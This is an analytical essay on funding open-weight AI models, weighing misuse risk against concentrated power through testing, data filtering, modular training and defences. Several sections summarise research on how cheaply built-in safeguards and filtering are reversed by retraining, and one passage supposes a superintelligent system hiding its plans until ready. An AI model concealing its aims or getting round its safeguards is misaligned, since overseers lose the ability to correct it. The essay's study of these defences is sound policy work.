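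The effect of liability on open models depends heavily on who is liable. Holding users liable does little to deter attackers whom the police can't identify, and may not deter those who expect to die. Holding services liable would cover companies that host open models but not people who run their own copies. Holding developers liable would cover every release, but a small laboratory might stop publishing because it couldn't afford to pay for harm strangers did with its model. Developer liability would reduce misuse partly by favoring companies rich enough to carry the risk.

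His other proposal is a "soft pause", which would cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Large AI chips would need regular authorisation to keep running. According to Bitcoinist, the design would make it impractical to authorise one device without authorising all the others. This is meant to stop whoever controls the pause from switching off rivals while keeping their own machines running.

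This is a clever way to reduce the conflict between control and concentration, because the authority could stop everyone but could not choose winners. The authority would still have power, since it could threaten to stop everyone unless it got its way. A state that had secretly built chips without the mechanism would also gain an enormous advantage. The pause targets industrial hardware, so someone with a small open model on a home computer could carry on. It therefore protects better against runaway frontier AI than against an individual with a model that is already dangerous.

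### The dispute with the Future of Life Institute turns on fragile safeguards

In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, and the institute raised about $500 million from it. That is roughly 11 times his 2026 pledge to open technology. Tallinn, who helped found the institute, has also funded it.

Buterin broke with the institute in March 2026. One of his objections was that safeguards built into AI models are too fragile to rely on for safety. This is a fair criticism of open models, but it applies less to closed ones, because the company can repair a safeguard after somebody gets past it.

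However, the fragility of safeguards doesn't by itself favour openness. Someone who believes that safeguards always fail could invest in defences, as Buterin does, or keep dangerous weights from being published. The choice depends on how quickly defenders can prepare, so Buterin's approach is more convincing for software than for pandemics.

The break also shows that grants are hard to use as a hedge, because a donor who gives away a huge sum can't easily rebalance later. If Buterin now thinks the institute's approach increases the risk of concentration, he would have to offset it with much less money than he gave.

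### OpenAI publishes weaker weights and sells access to stronger ones

OpenAI has a larger stake in both sides than either donor. It signed the July 2026 letter supporting open models and publishes the gpt-oss models, but it keeps its most capable models closed.

This arrangement lets OpenAI spread a fairly capable model while keeping the power to withdraw its best ones. It also suits the business, because a free model can attract developers and weaken competitors without giving away everything OpenAI charges for. Both motives would lead OpenAI to release a good model but not its best, so outsiders can't tell how much each one matters.

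OpenAI came closer than the other funders holding both bets to estimating the misuse that an open release might add. Besides running its worst-case test of gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous biology from the training data and offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new problems after the release. It did not estimate how much the release would spread power, and argued for that benefit only in general terms.

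The company's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has far more money for prevention than Tallinn or Buterin. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and what it called AI resilience, meaning defences against the harm AI might do. It set no timetable for the full amount and did not say how it would divide the money. The next month, OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company developing defences against biological threats.

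The foundation owned about 26% of the OpenAI company when it made the commitment. Most of its wealth therefore depends on investors' expectations for a business that mainly sells closed models. If open competitors forced OpenAI's prices down, control over AI would spread, but the foundation, unlike a donor that holds cash, would have less to spend on resilience.

The size of the commitment could still make the arrangement worthwhile. Spending 1% of the $25 billion on preventing biological misuse would provide $250 million, more than 100 times what SecureBio and SecureDNA received in Tallinn's 2025 round. The money would be most reassuring if the foundation paid for defences before OpenAI published models that made them necessary, but the public commitment doesn't link the foundation's spending to OpenAI's model releases.

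### The US promotes open models to win a race

On paper, the US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 covers both bets fairly completely. It encourages American developers to publish open models and calls for wider access to computing power for startups and academics. It also directs federal agencies to test frontier models for security risks, and would require federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

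But the plan supports open models mostly because they could become global standards built on American technology, and its subtitle mentions winning a race. It aims to prevent Chinese dominance but would allow American dominance, which would still leave people in Kenya or Brazil dependent on a foreign country for their next model.

The plan covers open models in its part on innovation, and biosecurity and testing in its part on international security. It lets developers choose between open and closed release. It does not set a level of biological or hacking ability above which the government would stop encouraging publication, or specify how much extra DNA screening a stronger open model would require.

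The government's later actions show the same split. The National Science Foundation is helping to pay for Ai2's open models, while CAISI tests open models for dangerous capabilities. Most of the open models CAISI has examined are Chinese, so it can use its results to warn Americans about weights that are already public, but not to delay their release. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 worked only because the model was closed. An official who wants control in an emergency therefore has a reason to prefer closed models, even while another official promotes open ones.

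France more clearly pays for independence from foreign suppliers. It gave €100 million to Current AI, and its public investment bank, Bpifrance, has backed Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. In early 2025 France also set up a national institute to evaluate AI safety and security. Mistral has commercial reasons to release open models and would probably have done so without public money. The government may therefore have changed Europe's position in the industry more than it changed what an attacker could download.

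The UK has mostly paid for testing and public computing power, so it has less conflict to manage. Its AI Security Institute measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, and in 2025 its researchers worked with EleutherAI on training open models that never learn dangerous biology. This is one of the few cases where a funder of misuse prevention has worked directly on an open model, instead of funding openness in one programme and defences in another.

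### Coefficient Giving has favoured containment without publishing a policy on open weights

Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is a major funder of both AI safety and biosecurity, so its view of open weights could affect a large part of the field, but it does not appear to have published one.

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, published 12 tentative ideas for US policy on the foundation's website. They included export controls on frontier models, licences to develop them and strict security to limit their spread. Those rules would make it hard for a developer to publish frontier weights, since an export control that applied to everyone would also cover a public download. A programme officer's ideas are not necessarily the foundation's policy, but these suggest that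 people there had noticed the danger of spreading weights before most of today's strong open models existed.

Open Philanthropy's support for EleutherAI doesn't contradict Muehlhauser's ideas, because EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models. A foundation can want researchers to have small models whose internals they can examine while opposing the release of the most capable ones. Saying so publicly would help applicants, who otherwise have to guess from approved grants which open models the foundation will support.

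### Real overlap is rare among donors and more common where money has other purposes

All these funders hold both bets to some degree, but very few pay for open weights that might give attackers something new. Tallinn's fund paid for research and advocacy, and Buterin pledged his money to verifiable devices and software. The two bets overlap more directly at OpenAI and in governments, which have commercial or national reasons to want open models whether or not these prevent a monopoly.

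| Holder | Pays for open weights? | How it handles the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No well-known developer in 2025 | Separate evaluators, with no explicit price |
| Buterin | Mostly funds open tools and defences | States the conflict and argues that defence can resolve it |
| OpenAI | Yes, below its own frontier | Tested the added misuse but did not value the spread of power |
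| US government | Yes, through Ai2 | Promotes openness and safety in separate programmes |
| Coefficient Giving | Has supported EleutherAI's research | No published policy on open weights |

Buterin is the only funder in the table who treats the conflict as a central problem and proposes a general answer. Even he hasn't said how much extra misuse he would accept for a given reduction in concentrated power, or which model would be too dangerous to publish. His answer depends on choosing technologies for which this tradeoff is small.

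Donors like Tallinn fund hardly any open-weight models, so they have a reasonable excuse for not weighing the benefits of open weights against the risks. They have more reason to estimate whether their grants for restrictive policies could concentrate power, because those grants might offset their other funding. OpenAI and the US government have less excuse. Both can test a model before it is published, both pay for some of the defences against misuse, and either could say in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it keep the weights closed until those defences were ready.

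## Can power be spread with less added misuse?

A funder who fears both monopoly and misuse has options besides publishing every model or publishing none. Developers can test models before release or leave dangerous knowledge out of them. Donors can pay for defences, or for ways of spreading control that don't involve frontier weights. Governments can wait for a first serious harm before they restrict anything.

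### Testing prevents misuse only if developers act on the results

In Anthropic's July 2026 post, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he asked for three other measures. He said the US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He also wanted it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks brings Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. Finally, he called for mandatory pre-release tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks (where a model acts against people's intentions). He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

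Amodei aims the first two measures mainly at authoritarian governments, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if both measures worked, open models would fall further behind. Attackers would then have weaker open models, but so would ordinary users, and Amodei does not discuss that drawback.

Testing of AI models in the US is still voluntary. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies for up to 30 days' access to any model above a classified threshold. The order rules out compulsory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier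 models*.

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models' hacking ability in August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The government still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

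Exempting weak open models makes sense, but price doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro was very cheap to run but only months behind the best closed models. Testing before release also matters more for open models, because nobody can recall them.

Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework specifically for open models near the frontier. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and at Z.ai. They sort releases into three zones:

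- A green model is safe enough to publish even after people have removed its safeguards or retrained it to do harm.
- A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, for example to vetted researchers first.
- A red model stays unpublished until the developer has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

Developers are supposed to measure what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, not how the model behaves as released. An open model therefore counts as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The threshold also depends on how well society can cope with misuse. For example, DNA screening might make it acceptable to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

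Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Security partners tested it first, then customers could use it through Z.ai's service, and the weights came last. This gave defenders a short head start, but Anthropic's tests showed that the strengthened safeguards didn't help once someone had removed the model's refusals. Gradual release therefore protects people mainly while it is under way, unless defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses the model can attack.

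The framework is voluntary, and one careless developer can undo much of its benefit. Suppose four developers could publish a model with some dangerous hacking skill, in January, March, April and September. If only the September developer ignores the framework, testing delays attackers by eight months, but if the March developer ignores it, the delay is only two months. This problem is realistic, because DeepSeek and Alibaba published rivals to gpt-oss without comparable evaluations.

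Amodei responds that testing has to be global. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten it too. Z.ai helped write the framework, which is a small sign that Chinese developers are open to such rules. Hosting sites could also refuse to carry untested frontier models, which would at least slow casual users.

David Krueger warned that even if every developer took part, a clean test result could not show that a model was safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that governments recognise keeping frontier weights private as one of the strongest safeguards, but lack a clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

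Developers lose little independence if the rules exempt weaker models, but whoever runs the tests gains power. In June, OpenAI called for compulsory testing by CAISI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* objects that such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market. Public funding for the tests would help smaller developers, as would publishing the threshold for testing, because developers can't plan for a classified one.

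### Filtering stops a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned dangerous material, and attackers can often remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), joint work by EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tried filtering the material out of the training data instead.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They listed terms that appear in papers on risky biology and, for the strictest version, dropped every document containing at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In a gentler version, a second AI model picked out harmless documents to keep during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated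 subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then imitated an attacker by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after the initial training usually fail within several hundred.

The researchers tested small models, much weaker than the ones people worry about, using written questions about harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suggest that the result may depend on how a developer filters. They also think filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics.

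A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant research summary next to each question, the filtered models answered well. They could block this with a second safeguard, which scrambles how the model processes dangerous topics, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. They point out that someone who can find the documents could read them directly, so the model may add little. But beginners may need the model's help to apply what they read.

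Most users would lose almost nothing from filtering. A hospital's record-keeping software, for example, doesn't need advanced virology. Researchers who study infections would lose more, because closed models already refuse some of their legitimate questions and a filtered open model might lack the information to answer them. They could get around this by giving the model the relevant papers, though the method's main weakness is that people who want to misuse the model could do the same.

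Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to keep sensitive knowledge in a model without giving it to everyone. They add a small group of extra neurons to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it stores what it learns mostly in the virology neurons. A developer can later delete that group, called a module, to remove most of the virology knowledge.

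They tested this on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and retraining restored the knowledge about as slowly. With four modules, one training run gave 16 possible versions of a model. The method also isolated dangerous knowledge better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can label all of the internet correctly.

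A developer could publish a model without its virology module and let vetted laboratories use the complete version. Most users would get an independent copy that was just as good for their work. The developer would still decide who could use the virology module, but it would have far less control than if it kept the whole model closed.

Amodei mentions modular training as a promising way to make open models safer, but it is still at an early stage. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used it in Claude and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has tested it at frontier scale, and some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

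### Hacking is much harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents. Details about a particular virus fit that description, but most hacking knowledge doesn't. A model that learns how programs work also learns a lot about how they fail. It can also run code, check the result and try again, but it can't rediscover facts about a virus without a laboratory.

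Defenders also need most of the same knowledge as attackers. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to interpret a log full of attack commands, and a model that had never learned about attacks might have been useless to them. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also removing defensive skill.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their four subjects, and removing it worked by their measure, which was how well a model predicted text about security. They didn't test whether the model could find or exploit software flaws, and a model that predicts security papers poorly could still be good at that.

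Filtering is also less effective against abuse imagery than against biological misuse. Developers can and should leave illegal images out of the training data, but users can still adapt an image model to imitate a real person using a few photos of them.

### Tamper resistance may never do more than delay attackers

Vitalik Buterin's complaint that built-in safeguards are too fragile to rely on is well supported. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable text.

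Their own experiments used protein models, which are trained on the building blocks of proteins rather than on words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. Retraining restored most of the lost ability. Retraining the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, cost at most about $80, roughly three to six times as much as retraining a model about a fifth of its size.

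If the cost of reversing a safeguard keeps rising in proportion to a model's size, a safeguard that costs $100 to reverse at 7 billion weights would cost $10,000 at 700 billion. That might stop a teenager, but not a group that can pay for a laboratory. If the price of the computing required fell by two-thirds each year, the cost would drop to about $370 after three years. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues at that size, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

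O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding the right text than getting enough computing power. The dataset they used to imitate an attacker and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think real weapons knowledge could be harder to collect. However, only one group has to pay this cost if it then shares the altered model.

Newer methods make removed knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering training data with a common way of deleting knowledge from a finished model, using medical text as a harmless substitute. Restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as much text after filtering whole documents as it did after deletion, and 13 times as much after filtering individual tokens. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout training. In a model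 with a billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore it as after filtering alone.

These improvements are large, but they don't guarantee that a model will resist the next attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that removing information from a model does not by itself make relearning slow.

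Safeguards also have a limit, because an attacker will never pay more to restore an ability than it would cost to train a similar model without the safeguard. That training cost falls as chips and methods improve. AI agents can increasingly do the engineering, so attackers' lack of programming skill will protect people less and less.

Still, a delay can be worth funding if it costs little and someone uses the time to build defences. Ryan Greenblatt's guess that filtering might cut biological risk by a factor of two or three seems plausible for beginners working alone, but optimistic for a skilled team that can retrain a model.

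### Defences work against every model, including those already released

Testing and filtering only affect future models from developers who cooperate. DNA screening also works against someone using a model released last year, a stolen closed model or no AI at all. It doesn't restrict who can use AI, so it takes away almost no independence. If Tse and colleagues are right that the danger threshold depends on society's defences, better defences make it safe to publish more capable models.

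In the earlier invented example, a model that supplied all the knowledge made an attack ten times as likely to succeed. If screening cut the attacker's chance of obtaining the materials from 10% to 1%, it would cancel that increase.

The main objection is that an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would help, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter oversight of such orders in their Transformer article. Screeners would also have to keep up with AI design tools, which may propose sequences unlike those of any known pathogen. Screening is therefore likely to stop many more beginners than state programmes.

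Pathogen detection limits the size of an attack rather than its chance of success. If infections double every week, noticing an outbreak three weeks earlier lets responders act when it is an eighth of the size. That helps only if hospitals have protective equipment and officials act on the warning. Detection also works against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted even if nobody uses AI to attack.

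For software, the most useful defence may be helping organisations that install fixes slowly. In June, Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. Tom's Hardware names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators the clearinghouse should work with. Donors could also pay for technicians and for replacing devices that will never receive a fix, neither of which would help an attacker.

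Giving defenders a new model first uses the existing lag. Suppose an open model is useful for 12 months before better ones replace it. If defenders get it three months early, the public loses a quarter of that benefit but still gets the weights. The delay is more worthwhile for software than for biology, where defences can take years.

Someone also has to choose the defenders. The June order gives federal agencies a role in choosing which companies see new models early, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this against companies they are in conflict with. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but foreign hospitals and small firms would still need someone to represent them.

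These defences are no use if they arrive too late. Companies have little reason to provide detection, because it protects millions of people who will never contribute to it. Governments have to pay for most of the defences, and they often underfund protection against disasters that haven't happened yet. That is also a reason for donors to start now.

### People need computers and competition as well as weights

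*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that debates about openness focus too much on whether a developer publishes the weights and too little on computing, cost and ease of use. In early 2025, the chips needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000, not including servers, electricity and staff.

At those prices, a $10 million grant could have bought chips for about 39 organisations to run DeepSeek v3. Many more organisations could have shared a public computing centre. The centre would not have to publish anything new, and its operator could suspend anyone who used it to plan an attack. It would also address the shortage of computing power, which open weights do not address.

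However, a government that owns the only public centre can watch its users or cut them off. Several centres with different owners, such as universities in different countries, would make this harder. Users would still be less protected than they are on their own hardware, and the centres would have far less computing power than the frontier companies.

Researcher access can preserve another benefit of openness by letting outsiders look for flaws and hidden loyalties in a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users. But one careless or dishonest user could leak them, and the leak would be as irreversible as an open release. It is safer to let researchers examine and retrain a model on the developer's computers.

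The developer might admit only friendly researchers, so an independent body should choose who gets access. Even then, the researchers would learn about the model without gaining control over it. They could expose a plot to misuse AI, but the arrangement wouldn't give anyone a model to resist it with.

Authorities can use competition law against the chip makers and cloud companies that gain from open weights, with almost no added misuse. They could block mergers, or stop a cloud company from making it expensive for customers to leave. But cases can take years, and more competition among frontier developers might leave them less time for safety. Because competition law does nothing to stop the government that enforces it from abusing AI, it suits a funder who worries about prices and lock-in better than one who expects a coup.

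Among these options, only smaller open models give people a copy that nobody can switch off. Solaiman and colleagues note that an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 model can run on a personal computer. A clinic that uses such a model to summarise records gets most of the independence it needs, and releasing the model does not give attackers anything close to frontier capabilities.

Small models keep improving, so a limit based on size would eventually let through abilities that people now consider dangerous. A limit based on tested ability would avoid this. It would also catch a small biological design tool or video model that could do more harm than a large chatbot.

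Even together, these measures would leave the most capable models with a few companies. They reduce everyday dependence on those companies and improve outside scrutiny, but they wouldn't do much against a small group with exclusive access to the best AI. A funder that thinks open frontier weights would prevent a takeover would give up most of what it wanted by backing these measures instead.

### Waiting for a first disaster is a better case for neutrality than for funding releases

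On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who worry about AI should stay neutral on open models until the models cause some limited harm. He thinks the public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a threat but reacts strongly once the harm happens, as it did after 9/11 and Covid. Campaigners should therefore push for early action only when it would be too late to act after the first harm.

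He thinks an AI takeover meets that test, because a superintelligent system would hide its plans until it was ready. He thinks hacking doesn't, because it would cause billions of dollars in damage and provoke a crackdown long before the internet collapsed. He also thinks supporters of open models are too strong to defeat in advance, so opponents would use up influence they need for other causes by trying. And the supporters might be right that defenders can cope, in which case everyone would keep the benefits of open models.

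Waiting preserves independence at first, but it prevents no misuse until somebody has been hurt. It is weakest in biology, where the first attack anyone notices could already be a pandemic. A frightened government might also write rules that concentrate power more than carefully written ones would.

Alexander's theory of how governments react is also less reliable than he suggests. Abuse imagery made with open models has harmed people for years, and those models are still easy to download. The White House finalised its testing framework weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face, but Trump had ordered the framework before the break-in, and it exempted lower-cost open models. A larger disaster might provoke a stronger response, but not necessarily the right one.

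Alexander's argument is strongest as advice about campaigning. A donor can choose not to campaign for a ban and still refuse to pay for a frontier release, since refusing uses up no political influence. Alexander also accepts policies that are good for other reasons and happen to hurt open models, as long as their supporters admit the side effect. His case for waiting is not a reason to postpone DNA screening or software fixes.

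### A funder who fears both should pay for defences and everyday independence first

This ranking assumes that the funder takes both dangers seriously, that its main worry about power is dependence on a few suppliers, and that a takeover isn't likely within the next year or two.

1. Biological defences and help with software fixes come first, because they reduce misuse from every model and restrict nobody's access to AI. This assumes that more money would get them working sooner. The evaluators for Jaan Tallinn's fund expected quickly diminishing returns from extra money for SecureBio and SecureDNA, so a large donor would need to find more places to spend it.
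2. Shared computing and smaller open models come next, including help for clinics and firms that want to run them. They do more than defences to spread control and add little misuse, provided that someone tests the models for dangerous abilities first. Competition advocacy belongs here too, for funders who can wait years for results.
3. Independent testing and researcher access are worth funding if developers will let outsiders in and act on what they find. Without that cooperation, the money buys warnings that developers can ignore.
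4. Research on filtering and modular training is a cheaper gamble. It deserves more if the cost of reversing these safeguards keeps rising with model size, and less if attackers keep finding shortcuts. Funders can already require biological filtering in any large open model they support, but they shouldn't treat a filtered model as safe for that reason alone.
5. New frontier weights come last. A grant for them makes sense only after tests for hacking and biological ability, worst-case retraining and a head start for defenders, and only if similar weights aren't already available.

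A funder who expects a small group to seize power soon would rank these options differently. Shared computing might come first, but it should be spread among institutions that could resist such a group, because a government could shut down a single centre. Releasing frontier weights would also rank higher, since waiting would be riskier. But the weights would help only if they reached people with enough hardware to run them, and the funder would have to accept that attackers would get them at the same time.
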